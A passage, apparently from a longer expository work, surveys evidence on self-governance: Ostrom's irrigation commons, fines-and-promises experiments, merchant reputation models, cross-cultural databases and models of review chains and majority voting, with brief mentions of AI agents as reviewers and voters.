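7. Outside governments let the users make their own rules. If a farmer who lost in the Thursday court could persuade a distant official to cancel the rule, other farmers would soon try the same thing.
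8. Large systems have several levels of organisation. After the court session the syndics meet again to decide when all seven canals should change to the rules for low water. No canal could decide this alone, because they all draw on the same river.

### Why small fines were enough

The town of Castellón had a very similar irrigation system, and its books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486. They record 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second, more than one a day. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. Ostrom used the books to estimate how often people stole water. About 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal, and the books record roughly 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would have been only about 3%.

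The rules allowed heavy fines, but offenders usually paid a few pennies at most, depending on the offence and probably on what they could afford. Two-thirds of the people fined in a given year appear in the book only once.

Ostrom explains this by arguing that most farmers made a conditional commitment. They were willing to follow the rules as long as most others did, and nobody wanted to be the only one who went without water. Monitoring helped because it showed them that others were complying. A fine of a few pennies also reassured the offender, because it showed that the guards were catching people. A heavy fine for stealing water once, to save a dying crop, might have made a mostly honest farmer resentful. Severe penalties were for people who kept offending.

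Monitoring also took little effort. The next farmer in line was already waiting at the canal and had good reason to notice if the previous turn ran too long. Anyone who reported an offence received a third of the fine.

How much rule-breaking a community can tolerate depends on the damage that one offence can do. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard patrolling the common land before the official opening day found thirty people, including the heads of several leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable gardens. They thought the headman had set the opening day too late and that they would lose their crops if they waited. The village still penalised them, but asked for a donation to its school instead of the usual bottle of sake. In Shiwa, another Japanese village, a single farmer could have taken a large share of the water during a drought by breaking a dike, so all the men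 patrolled the dikes together every night until the drought ended.

### Testing the principles

Ostrom chose these communities because they had lasted, and she described her list as still quite speculative. Systems that collapsed might have had the same features. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) looked for evidence on this in 91 later studies, which yielded 77 cases of communities managing forests, fisheries, pastures or irrigation. For each case, the review recorded which principles the community followed and whether it had managed its resource successfully over the long term. It split three of the principles in two, making eleven in all. The table shows how many communities succeeded with and without each one.

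| Feature | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules suited to local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitoring | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
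| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick and cheap settlement of disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Freedom from outside interference | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Several levels of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The totals differ because many studies lacked information on some of the features. Every feature was associated with success, but the strength of the association varied a lot and was greatest for monitors who answered to the users. In the Jylachitti forest in Nepal, local households hired two guards, paid them and checked their work. In Dhulikhel, another Nepali forest, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much timber.

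A feature can be linked to success without causing it. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards for forests that were already in trouble.

Cox and colleagues also collected objections to the principles, most of them theoretical. Some critics think clear boundaries suit canals better than the grazing lands of the African Sahel, where groups of herders share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go. Others think trust matters more than formal rules. In Zimbabwe's Nkayi district, the researcher Frances Cleaver found that villagers would rather spend time reaching agreement than punish one another. Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete and are unsure whether it applies to much larger systems.

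Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, asked whether the features work better in combination. They re-examined 69 of the same cases, with three people coding each one. Their stricter definition of success required that the resource had not deteriorated and that the users had no serious problems of conflict or trust. The 39 successful communities had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features, and the 30 unsuccessful ones had 4.3.

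No single feature was enough for success. The best predictors were rules suited to local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions, and adding graduated sanctions raised the chances further. This may be why graduated sanctions look fairly weak in the table, which considers each feature separately. The best combination also depended on the resource. Clear rules about who could fish mattered most for mobile fish in open water, while monitoring mattered more for forests and canals. These findings are tentative because only 27 of the cases had complete information, and reanalyzing the same cases is not an independent test.

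### Promises and fines in the laboratory

Case studies can't show what the farmers of Valencia would have done without fines, but an experiment can compare similar groups under different rules. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested promises alone, fines alone, and promises backed by fines. The title refers to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought promises were only words unless someone could enforce them.

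In the main version, each of eight players had 25 tokens a round to divide between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents per token, and a shared resource. A token in the shared resource paid 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token the group had put there. The group earned the most if it put in 36 tokens altogether, when each of those tokens paid 14 cents. But any one player could then earn far more than 5 cents by adding another token, while the others bore most of the resulting loss. If all eight followed their own interest, the total would rise to 64.

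*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports the results of this and related experiments as a share of the greatest gain the group could have made from the resource. Groups that could neither talk nor fine each other did slightly worse than if they had never touched the resource (−3%). Groups that could talk face to face before each round reached 62%, even though choices were anonymous and promises were not binding. They broke their agreements 13% of the time, and scolding the unknown culprit often worked.

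Players in other groups couldn't talk but could pay a fee to fine another player. They used fines more than standard theory predicts and reached 39%, but the fees and fines wiped out the improvement. Most fines fell on players who had overused the resource, though a few seemed to be revenge by players who had been fined. Groups that had one discussion before fines became available reached 85%, or 69% after subtracting fees and fines.

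In the last version, six groups of experienced players could decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four groups agreed on a plan and a fine. They reached 93% and broke their agreements only 4% of the time. The other two groups reached 56% and broke theirs 42% of the time. The four groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, which could explain some of the gap. But the finding that fines work poorly without discussion doesn't depend on which groups chose them. In a later experiment that Ostrom helped run, talking also did more than penalties, according to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

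### Reputation among distant traders

Farmers on a canal can watch each other, but an eleventh-century merchant who shipped goods from Egypt to Sicily couldn't see what the agent there did with them. The agent might steal the money and blame a bad market.

From 1989 onwards, the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the Maghribi traders had solved this problem through reputation. They were Jewish merchants, many of them from what is now Tunisia, who traded around the Mediterranean and left hundreds of letters in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. In Greif's account, they hired agents from within the group, wrote to each other about how the agents behaved, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member. Around 1055, word spread that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him.

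Greif argued that self-interest was enough to make a merchant in Sicily give up a useful agent who had cheated somebody else. An honest agent had years of future work to protect. An agent whom other merchants already refused to hire had much less to lose by stealing again, so an employer would have to pay him more than an agent with a clean record to keep him honest.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this account in 2012. They argued that none of Greif's examples showed a boycott by the whole group, that the traders also took agents to court, and that the informal pressure came from smaller circles of trusted associates. Greif replied that their court cases mostly concerned matters such as settling a dead trader's estate, which required a legal procedure anyway. We can learn little from such cases about how merchants controlled living agents overseas. The two sides agree that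 reputation mattered, but disagree about how many people joined in punishing a cheat and how much the courts helped.

A simple model shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a trader can earn 3 units every round by trading honestly, or 5 units once by cheating. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit received next round. It is close to 1 for patient traders who expect to stay in business, and lower for traders who are impatient or likely to leave.

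First, suppose everybody boycotts a cheat for ever. An honest trader's earnings are worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ..., which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A cheat gets 5 and then nothing. Honesty pays at least as well when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 0.4.

Now suppose that only the victim refuses to trade again, and that in any round the chance of the two meeting is 1 in 100. The cheat gains 2 units immediately (5 instead of 3) and carries on trading with everyone else. The average loss in each later round is 3/100, or 0.03 units, and all those later losses together are worth 0.03δ/(1 − δ) today. Honesty pays when

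0.03δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 2/2.03, or about 0.985.

A trader with a discount factor of 0.9 would therefore stay honest in the first case, where a full boycott would mean losing 27 units of future trade, and cheat in the second, where losing one customer would mean losing 0.27. The trader stays honest in the first case because strangers would know about the theft. They could learn of it from a record that everyone consults, so shared records can replace personal acquaintance.

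The boycott doesn't have to be complete, either. The same trader no longer gains by cheating once the people who would refuse to deal with him afterwards account for about 7.4% (2/27) of his future trade. The numbers are invented, but they make the Maghribi dispute less important than it first appears, because a circle of associates much smaller than the whole group could have kept an agent honest if it supplied enough of his business.

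### Judges and records at the Champagne fairs

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries merchants from Italy, Flanders and many other places traded at a series of fairs in Champagne, east of Paris. Many were strangers to each other, and a merchant who cheated could leave before the victim found out. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, argued that judges could have made reputation work there by keeping the right records. In their model:

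1. Before making a deal, a merchant pays a small fee to ask the judge whether the other party has ignored an earlier judgment.
2. If the other party then cheats, the merchant can complain to the judge. Only merchants who asked beforehand have this right.
3. The judge decides the case and awards damages.
4. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records it, and merchants who ask in future will stay away.

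The judge needs no soldiers because a trader who refuses to pay damages loses all future trade. In the earlier example, a trader with a discount factor of 0.9 would pay any damages below 27 units to avoid that loss. Merchants pay the judge's fee because those who don't can't complain, and a partner who knows this has a reason to cheat them. Milgrom and colleagues stress that merchants have a reason to take each of these steps even though each costs something. Merchants also need far less information than under a system of gossip, since a single question to the judge is enough. But the judge must be honest, because a dishonest one could demand money to keep a false accusation out of the records.

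The history behind the model is doubtful. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that some research questions whether the "law merchant", the commercial customs that such judges supposedly applied, ever existed as a legal code. More importantly, the judges do not seem to have been private. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. They also rejected another theory, supported by Greif, that merchant communities enforced contracts by threatening each other with collective reprisals. Ogilvie, in *Medieval Champagne Fairs*, argues that the fairs flourished while the rulers of Champagne offered their services to all merchants, and declined when rulers reserved those services for privileged groups.

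This seriously weakens the fairs as an example of long-distance trade without a state. It weakens the model less, because the model depends on a trustworthy record and merchants who consult it, regardless of who pays the judge. But a public court could also seize goods and imprison debtors, so the success of the fairs can't show that records alone would have been enough.

### What these mechanisms depend on

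Communities and traders could manage with little force only under certain conditions, one of which was that people and households kept a lasting identity. A cheat who can come back under a new name escapes a boycott, and a household that can split in two gets around a per-household limit. Japanese villages therefore kept a register of households and let none divide without the village's permission. An AI agent may not meet this condition if its owner can copy or restart it.

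Members also need something to lose. Valencia's farmers couldn't take their fields elsewhere, and a Japanese village could banish a persistent offender. Some of the studies that Cox and colleagues reviewed found that cooperation weakened when people came to depend less on the shared resource, for instance after they gained access to outside markets. Less dependence has the same effect in the trading model as a smaller loss from the boycott. A trader who is about to retire is hard to deter for a similar reason.

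To enforce a rule, people must be able to observe conduct with reasonable effort, and communities often chose their rules with this in mind. A 1517 regulation in the Swiss village of Törbel barred citizens from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The villagers counted the cows when the herd arrived on the mountain, which they had to do anyway to divide the cheese, so nobody had to measure how much grass each animal ate.

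Finally, people are more willing to follow rules when they have a say in them. The laboratory groups that set their own fines did best, and governments have often done badly when they took away people's power to make their own rules. In the 1950s and 1960s, many developing countries nationalised their land and water. The old local limits lost their legal force, but the governments couldn't afford enough guards, so in practice anyone could take what they liked. But usually only recognised members have a say in the rules. Törbel's citizens voted on the village statutes, but under a law of 1483 an outsider who bought land there gained no right to use the common pasture or fell timber.

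## What do comparisons across many societies show?

Most of the governments and communities described so far attracted attention because they lasted, grew large or left good records. A writer can also find an individual historical case to illustrate almost any theory. Some researchers therefore compare dozens or hundreds of societies. They turn written descriptions into numbers, a step called coding, and look for features that tend to occur together.

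### Why larger groups add layers

The archaeologist Gregory Johnson argued in *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress* (1982) that larger groups find it harder to make decisions together because the number of pairs of people grows faster than the group itself. He called this strain scalar stress. A group of n people contains (n² − n)/2 pairs, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of pairs. For example, a group of 6 contains 15 pairs, and a group of 12 contains 66.

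Johnson drew on experiments in which small groups solved problems. Leaders emerged most often in groups of about six. In larger groups without a leader, members agreed less and were less satisfied with the group's performance. Groups of fewer than six sometimes did better without a leader. Johnson suspected that six was close to the limit of what one person can keep track of, but he said he couldn't really explain the number.

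Many societies without formal rulers have far more than six people. Johnson argued that they manage this by reducing the number of parties to a decision. The !Kung San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, spent the rainy season in small camps of a few nuclear families and the dry season in larger camps, where related families lived side by side as extended families. A camp of 40 people contained only three or four extended families. If each extended family first settled its own view, three or four parties had to agree instead of 40. The Haudenosaunee council reached agreement in stages in much the same way. Johnson found similar numbers among twelve groups in highland New Guinea. Average clan size ranged from 39 to 650 people across the groups, but the largest political units contained about four clans on average and never more than eight.

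Johnson tested the idea on records of serious disputes among the !Kung. Camps of 40 to 60 people had three or four a year, while a camp of 100 to 150 had about one every two weeks. The larger camp had 2.5 times as many people but about 7.6 times as many disputes. If disputes rose in proportion to the number of pairs of extended families, the ratio would be 7.4, and for pairs of individuals it would be 6.3. He concluded that the extended family was the unit that mattered. The data are too rough to support this conclusion, since the dispute rates come from a few camps and he estimated the number of families from averages. But they suggest that disputes rise faster than population.

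When agreement in stages no longer works, a group can split up or put some members in charge of the rest. According to Johnson, groups more often split, unless people had nowhere else to go or gained a lot by staying together. The advantage of a hierarchy is that each new layer multiplies the number of people it can hold. If the basic unit has 10 people and each official supervises six units, one layer of officials joins 60 people, two layers join 360, and three join 2,160.

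The six in this example is realistic as an average, but how many subordinates one official can manage evidently depends on the work. The chief executives of 52 organisations around Birmingham, England, had 6.08 direct subordinates on average, with a range of 2 to 14. Prefectural offices in late imperial China supervised between five and six units on average, with a range of 1 to 24. The offices with the most units were in core regions, where they did little except collect taxes, and those with the fewest were in outlying regions, where they also had to prevent armed unrest.

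Population alone is a poor guide to how a society organises itself. It helps predict that a kingdom will have more types of official than a village, but not which of two villages will have more. Johnson re-examined data on 24 societies, from groups of about 50 people to Thailand with 20 million. Across all 24, population and the number of types of official had a correlation of 0.905 (1 means that two things rise together perfectly, and 0 means that there is no such relationship). Among the ten societies with 50 to 500 people, the correlation was −0.019.

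### Revenue and local knowledge

Societies of similar size may differ partly because their rulers raised money in different ways. In *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, Blanton and Fargher (2009) tested the theory that rulers who depend on taxpayers have to bargain with them. They chose 30 states that had at least three levels of administration and left enough evidence about revenue and government. Ten were in sub-Saharan Africa, and the others included Athens, Ming China and the Inca Empire.

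They classified each state's revenue as internal, external or mixed. Internal revenue came mainly from taxes on the general population. External revenue came from sources such as the ruler's own estates, conquest, or control of long-distance trade. They then scored each state on three scales:

- Public goods covered roads, water supplies, public safety and food distribution, with higher scores if these reached most households.
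- Bureaucracy covered whether people could complain about officials, whether superiors could detect misconduct, and how the state recruited and paid its staff.
- Control over the ruler covered whether people could judge or remove a ruler and whether anyone limited the ruler's use of wealth.

For about 80% of the states, Blanton and Fargher scored the evidence separately and then settled their disagreements.

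The 16 states with internal or mixed revenue averaged 20.1 for public goods, and the 14 with external revenue averaged 13.2. The gap was smaller for bureaucracy (11 against 8) and for control over the ruler (11.4 against 8.7). Individual states often departed from the pattern.

| State | Main revenue | Public goods | Bureaucracy | Control over the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, 403–322 BCE | Mixed | 20 | 14 | 18 |
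| Ming China, 15th century | Internal | 22 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Lozi kingdom (now in Zambia), 1864–1900 | Mixed | 22 | 12 | 15 |
| Inca Empire, 1438–1532 | Mixed | 22 | 10 | 8 |
| Tibet, 1792–1951 | Internal | 19.5 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Egypt, 1479–1213 BCE | External | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Edo Japan, 18th century | External | 16.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Lamu (now in Kenya), 1800–1870 | External | 10 | 11.5 | 14.5 |

The Inca and Egyptian rulers provided a lot for their subjects while accepting few limits on their own power. In Lamu, a Swahili trading town, rulers were tightly limited but provided little. Across the whole sample, the link between public goods and control over the ruler was weak enough that it could be due to chance, so broad taxation predicts public goods better than it predicts consent.

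It is also unclear whether broad taxation or good administration came first. Each may produce the other, since a state with honest and competent officials can collect taxes from more people. Blanton and Fargher acknowledge that their method can't show how the tax systems developed or who thought of the new institutions. They also left out how willingly people paid, which is central to the theory, because the evidence was too patchy.

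Blanton (2017), in *Collective Action in State Building, Past and Present*, later compared 30 premodern states with 30 contemporary ones and found roughly the same proportion of autocratic states in each group. This counts against the idea that states have steadily become more accountable. *Food, markets, and governance* (Blanton and Feinman 2025) compares early imperial China, Athens and England in more depth, using access to food to study how economic life and politics affected each other.

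*Origins of Early Democracy* (2020), by Ali Ahmed and the political scientist David Stasavage, puts more weight on what rulers knew. It argues that rulers were more likely to govern with a council when they couldn't tell how much their subjects were able to pay. If harvests differ from valley to valley and a ruler can't tell how good each one was, he may demand too little and lose revenue, or demand too much and drive people to resist or leave. The people in each valley know how good their harvest was, and they have more reason to reveal it if they have a say in the tax.

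Ahmed and Stasavage tested this on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, 186 mostly pre-industrial societies that anthropologists had selected to represent different cultures. Councils were more common where the land's suitability for farming varied over short distances. There were also signs that a bureaucracy could replace a council, because officials who can measure the harvest don't need to ask others how large it was. The test's weakness is that varied land could encourage councils for other reasons, for instance by making it harder for one ruler to dominate several valleys.

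This seems to conflict with Blanton and Fargher's finding that bureaucracy and control over the ruler went together (a correlation of 0.76). But their bureaucracy scale partly measures whether a state heard complaints and caught dishonest officials, so a state with excellent tax surveyors could still score badly.

### Does complexity develop along one path?

The Seshat databank is a much larger project, in which historians and archaeologists help code what is known about past societies. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) used it in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* to ask whether different aspects of complex societies develop together. They chose 30 places around the world and identified the polity that controlled each one at hundred-year intervals. A polity is any independent political unit, from a village to an empire. Some of these series begin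 as early as 9600 BCE.

Research assistants coded 51 variables, and specialists checked them. The team combined the variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest town, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, types of text, and money. All nine were clearly correlated with each other. The team then used principal component analysis to find the single scale that captures the most variation among cases. That scale captured 77% of it.

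To check that the pattern didn't come from only a few well-known regions, Turchin and colleagues left out one region at a time and tried to predict the traits of its polities from the other regions. This worked very well for North America and hardly at all for Southeast Asia, which had only eight polities to predict.

The 77% is less impressive than it sounds because anybody would expect the nine characteristics to increase together, as Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*. None of the nine measured how widely people shared power, and Turchin and colleagues were still collecting data on that. Two empires of the same size with similar roads, offices and archives could therefore get the same score even if one had an autocrat and the other an elected council.

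To find the order in which societies changed, Shin and colleagues re-examined the same data using a second scale, which captured another 6% of the variation and separated size from the handling of information. On average, polities first grew mainly in population and territory. Then writing, texts and money developed faster, and after that size again increased faster. Shin and colleagues inferred two thresholds. At the scale threshold, a polity becomes too large for its existing ways of handling information. If it improves them enough to pass the information threshold, it can grow further.

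The Kansai region of Japan fits this sequence. Around 400 CE its rulers were extending their interests into Korea and trying to regularize their communications. The region passed the information threshold by 500, and by 600 it was acquiring a national treasury, Chinese script and a formal law code. *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, a follow-up by Kohler, Bird and Wolpert, suggests that writing, and perhaps money, may be an important bottleneck for growth.

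The thresholds are best treated as a promising hypothesis. Shin and colleagues identified them mainly by inspecting graphs of averages, and describe them as porous. The 414 entries represent only 285 polities, because many entries describe the same state a century later. In the Americas, only the Inca Empire passed the information threshold, and it kept its records on knotted cords. The sample omitted the Maya and the Aztecs. Shin and colleagues suggest that some societies may have collapsed because they outgrew their ability to handle information, but the databank was too small to test this.

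### Institutions inside larger states

Carugati and Schneider's governance archaeology database records collective governance wherever they find it, including village councils inside kingdoms and empires. A single score for each state hides these smaller bodies. Carugati and Schneider began collecting data in 2021. When they described the project in 2023, it covered over 100 communities and about 450 institutions, along with mechanisms such as juries and voting.

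The Kuba Kingdom in Central Africa shows what difference this makes. Carugati and Schneider found collective governance in its villages and rule by kings and nobles above them. Blanton and Fargher scored the whole kingdom 8.5 for control over the ruler, which is below average. Both descriptions can be correct, but either one alone would give a misleading idea of how the Kuba lived.

Large assemblies appear in the database almost as often as smaller councils, which counts against the common assumption that broad participation only works in small communities. The database doesn't show how common assemblies were in history, because the project set out to find cases of collective governance.

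Carugati and Schneider warn against inferring what an institution did from its name. Later writers often supplied labels such as "assembly" or "election", and the sources may not show whether the people present could refuse anything. The Soviet parliament would count as a large assembly by its name alone. Collective governance is also not always good governance, since a village may run its own affairs while an empire exploits it.

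Carugati and Schneider also worry about appropriation. Many of the communities in the database suffered conquest or colonisation, and outsiders who now borrow their institutions could repeat what the founders of the United States did to the Haudenosaunee. Carugati and Schneider want people who adapt an institution to say where it came from and build lasting relationships with its living descendants. They also want those descendants to have a share in governing the data about their ancestors. They had not yet worked out how to do this in practice.

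### Why the evidence about causes is weak

Even a strong pattern in these databases may not show what caused what. One difficulty is that the societies in these samples, like the communities Ostrom chose, tend to be ones that lasted. Turchin and colleagues included a polity only if it existed at the turn of a century, so they would have missed a kingdom that rose in 1210 and fell in 1290. Blanton and Fargher needed states with abundant records, which short-lived states seldom leave.

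Societies also borrow from their neighbours. If ten kingdoms adopt the same script and tax system from one empire, they provide closer to one piece of evidence than ten that writing and taxation develop together. The statistician Francis Galton raised this problem in 1889. Researchers can reduce it by choosing societies from distant regions or by testing predictions on a whole region at a time, but conquest and trade have linked distant regions for thousands of years.

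The scores also depend on how researchers classify the evidence. Blanton and Fargher counted funding for temples and monasteries as a public good, which may help explain Tibet's high score. Another researcher might have classified the same spending as a way for rulers to keep the clergy loyal.

About 3,700 of the 21,000 values in the 2018 Seshat data were missing. Turchin and colleagues filled the gaps many times with different plausible values and analysed all the resulting datasets, because discarding every incomplete entry would have removed nearly half of the data and left a single observation for Australia and Oceania. The method is reasonable if the missing cases resemble the known ones, but the societies with the most gaps tend to be small and ancient, so they may differ from the rest.

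A dispute over religion shows how much gaps in the data can matter. Some scholars think belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped large societies to form by making strangers more trustworthy. *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) used Seshat and found instead that such beliefs appeared only after societies had grown to around a million people.

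*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the data and code from the original analysis. Of 801 observations, 490 (61%) listed belief in moralising gods as unknown. The original analysis treated all 490 as showing that the belief was absent, and the original paper didn't mention this. Only one of the twelve regions had a known absence of the belief before its first recorded presence.

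Most evidence about religion comes from writing, so a society may have held beliefs that were never recorded. In Hawaii, moralising gods first appear in the data when Europeans arrived and wrote about them, although historical reconstructions suggest that Hawaiians had held such beliefs well before. Most small, early societies left no writing, so treating a lack of records as a lack of belief makes moralising gods seem to arrive late, whatever people believed.

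When Beheim and colleagues removed the unknown cases, the model predicted moralising gods in much smaller societies and put their emergence about 960 years before the first record. Moving each first appearance back by just one century reversed the original result.

Borrowing between societies complicated this analysis too. In six of the twelve regions, the first record of moralising gods coincided with the arrival of conquerors or missionaries. Seshat also assigned a conquering empire's population to the places it conquered, so the population figure for the Deccan in India jumped from a few thousand to around 20 million within a century. *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, a reply by one of the original authors, argues that the critics mishandled these cases. It argues that the beliefs had spread from societies that were already complex,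 and that allowing for this confirms the original finding.

Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021, as Retraction Watch reported. Their new analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2022), used more data and corrected the treatment of the gaps. It again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralising gods. That may be right, but the 2019 data couldn't have settled the matter, because the answer depended on what the analysts assumed about 490 blanks.

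### Is there a best form of government?

The link between scale and structure is the best supported of these findings. Laboratory groups, ethnographic samples and the Seshat databank have different weaknesses, and all suggest that larger groups need more organisation. Very large polities had layers of officials and usually some way of keeping records. But no comparison shows how many layers a given population needs, and some fairly large communities did without permanent rulers by reaching agreement in stages.

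There is less evidence on revenue and consent. Rulers seem to have conceded more when they needed taxpayers' money or local people's knowledge, but Tibet and Lamu were exceptions. Large states could also limit their rulers. Ming China scored 14.5 for control over the ruler, compared with an average of about 10, although its limits came from moral codes and critical officials rather than votes.

The comparisons don't identify a best form of government. Athens, Ming China and the Lozi kingdom all scored well on Blanton and Fargher's three scales, but by different means. Athens relied on lotteries, short terms and audits. Ming China recruited salaried officials by competition and had a separate branch of government that collected complaints about them. Among the Lozi, the king's chief councillor was always a commoner and was the only council member expected to rebuke the king in private. The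 scales don't measure how long a state lasted or how well its people lived. Athens got the maximum score for control over its rulers, even though most adults living there had no vote.

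## What does theory say about reviewers, votes and central control?

Some simple mathematical models help explain why no single form of government performed best. In these models, the best arrangement depends on which mistakes harm the group most, how often members make the same mistake, and how much each member's task depends on the others'.

### How many approvals should work need?

A reviewer can err by rejecting good work or by approving bad work. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, argued that the way an organisation arranges its reviewers affects how often it makes each mistake. They compared two extremes: a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if every reviewer in a chain approves it, and a polyarchy, in which approval from any one reviewer is enough.

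Suppose each reviewer approves a project with probability p, independently of the others. A hierarchy of n reviewers then approves it with probability pⁿ, and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If five reviewers each approve good projects with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.3, the hierarchy approves 59% of the good projects and 0.24% of the bad ones. The polyarchy approves almost all of the good projects, but also 83% of the bad ones.

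*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees, which can require any number of approvals. The table applies the paper's formula to the same five reviewers.

| Approvals required out of five | Good work approved | Bad work approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (polyarchy) | 99.999% | 83% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 47% |
| 3 (majority) | 99.1% | 16% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 3.1% |
| 5 (hierarchy) | 59.0% | 0.24% |

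Sah and Stiglitz choose between the rows using a ratio, β, which is the organisation's loss from approving all the bad projects divided by its gain from approving all the good ones. For these reviewers, requiring four approvals is best when β is 1. Requiring all five is best only if β is above about 11.6, and requiring a majority is best if β is between about 0.03 and 0.55. Requiring a single approval is best only if the gain from the good projects is at least about 800 times the loss from the bad ones.

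So neither extreme is best in most conditions. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* also finds that hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient. But *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes research by Knudsen and Levinthal, who found that polyarchies encourage exploration because a new idea needs only one supporter. Hierarchies tend to stick with what they already do.

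A hierarchy also takes less effort than a committee, because it stops at the first rejection, while a committee of five always carries out five reviews. The average number of reviews in a hierarchy is (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p), which in this example is 4.1 for good work and 1.4 for bad work, so the hierarchy saves more effort when more submissions are bad. But work it approves must go through five reviews one after another, while committee members can all review at once.

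The model takes the reviewers' error rates as fixed, although a reviewer who expects four others to check the same work may check it less carefully. Sah and Stiglitz show that, under plausible conditions, reviewers have no reason to vote against their own evidence, but they don't consider reviewers who save effort by approving almost everything. If each of the five carelessly approved bad work with probability 0.8, the chain would pass 33% of it (0.8⁵), more than the 30% that one careful reviewer would pass.

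### Sending work back

Rejected work can often return for another review. If each submission passes with probability p, approval takes 1/p rounds on average, and the chance of no approval after r rounds is (1 − p)ʳ. When p is 0.1, approval takes ten rounds on average, and about 21% of tasks still lack it after 15 rounds. When p is 0.2, 3.5% of tasks still lack approval after 15 rounds.

Several moderately strict gates can bring p down to 0.1. For example, if three gates each pass 46% of submissions, just under 10% get through all three.

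The 21% is also too low if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half the tasks pass with probability 0.18 in each round and the other half with probability 0.02. The average is still 0.1, but 39% of all tasks lack approval after 15 rounds, because nearly three-quarters of the hard ones have not passed. But if authors learn from the reviewers' comments, their chance of passing rises with each round and fewer tasks are left unapproved.

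Resubmission can also let bad work through. If the author keeps submitting the same bad work and the reviewer judges it afresh each time, the chance of approval within r attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ʳ, where p is the chance of approval on each attempt. This is the formula for a polyarchy, with attempts in place of reviewers. A reviewer who approves bad work 30% of the time would approve it within five attempts 83% of the time.

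Keeping a record of earlier objections makes this harder. Li Fan, the Tang official, wrote his objections on the edicts themselves, where the next reader would see them. Törnberg proposes another remedy for scientific journals in which AI agents are the authors and reviewers. Each submission would require credits in proportion to the reviewing it needs, and the people or organisations running the agents would earn credits by providing adequate reviews. He warns that this could encourage superficial reviewing, and suggests that the reviews themselves may need review.

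### When more voters help

In 1785 Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes on questions with two possible answers. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) states that the theorem assumes each voter is right or wrong independently of the others, and that all have the same chance of being right, which is greater than one half. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance approaches 100% as the group grows.

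If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of seven 87%, and a majority of 21 about 97%. Each extra voter adds less than the one before. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, similarly notes that building a completely reliable system from unreliable parts requires infinitely many parts, and therefore infinite cost.

A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't prevent correlated errors. Suppose that in 60% of cases all seven voters share a single judgement, which is right 70% of the time, and that they judge independently in the rest. The majority is then right in

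0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.87 = 0.77, or 77% of cases.

Adding more voters improves only the second term, so the result can never rise above 82%.

Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this kind of dependence is normal in courtrooms, because jurors rely on the same evidence. Even if the theorem treats jurors as independent once the evidence is fixed, some cases will have misleading evidence, and adding jurors in those cases makes the majority less likely to be right. If the evidence leaves each juror a 40% chance of being right, the majority of a seven-person jury is right 29% of the time.

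Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a limit for voters whose errors are partly shared. In their model, each voter's judgement combines something common to the whole group with something individual. The correlation between any two voters' underlying judgements is ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and close to 1 if they are nearly identical. As the group grows, the individual errors cancel out but the common ones stay. A very large majority still errs with probability

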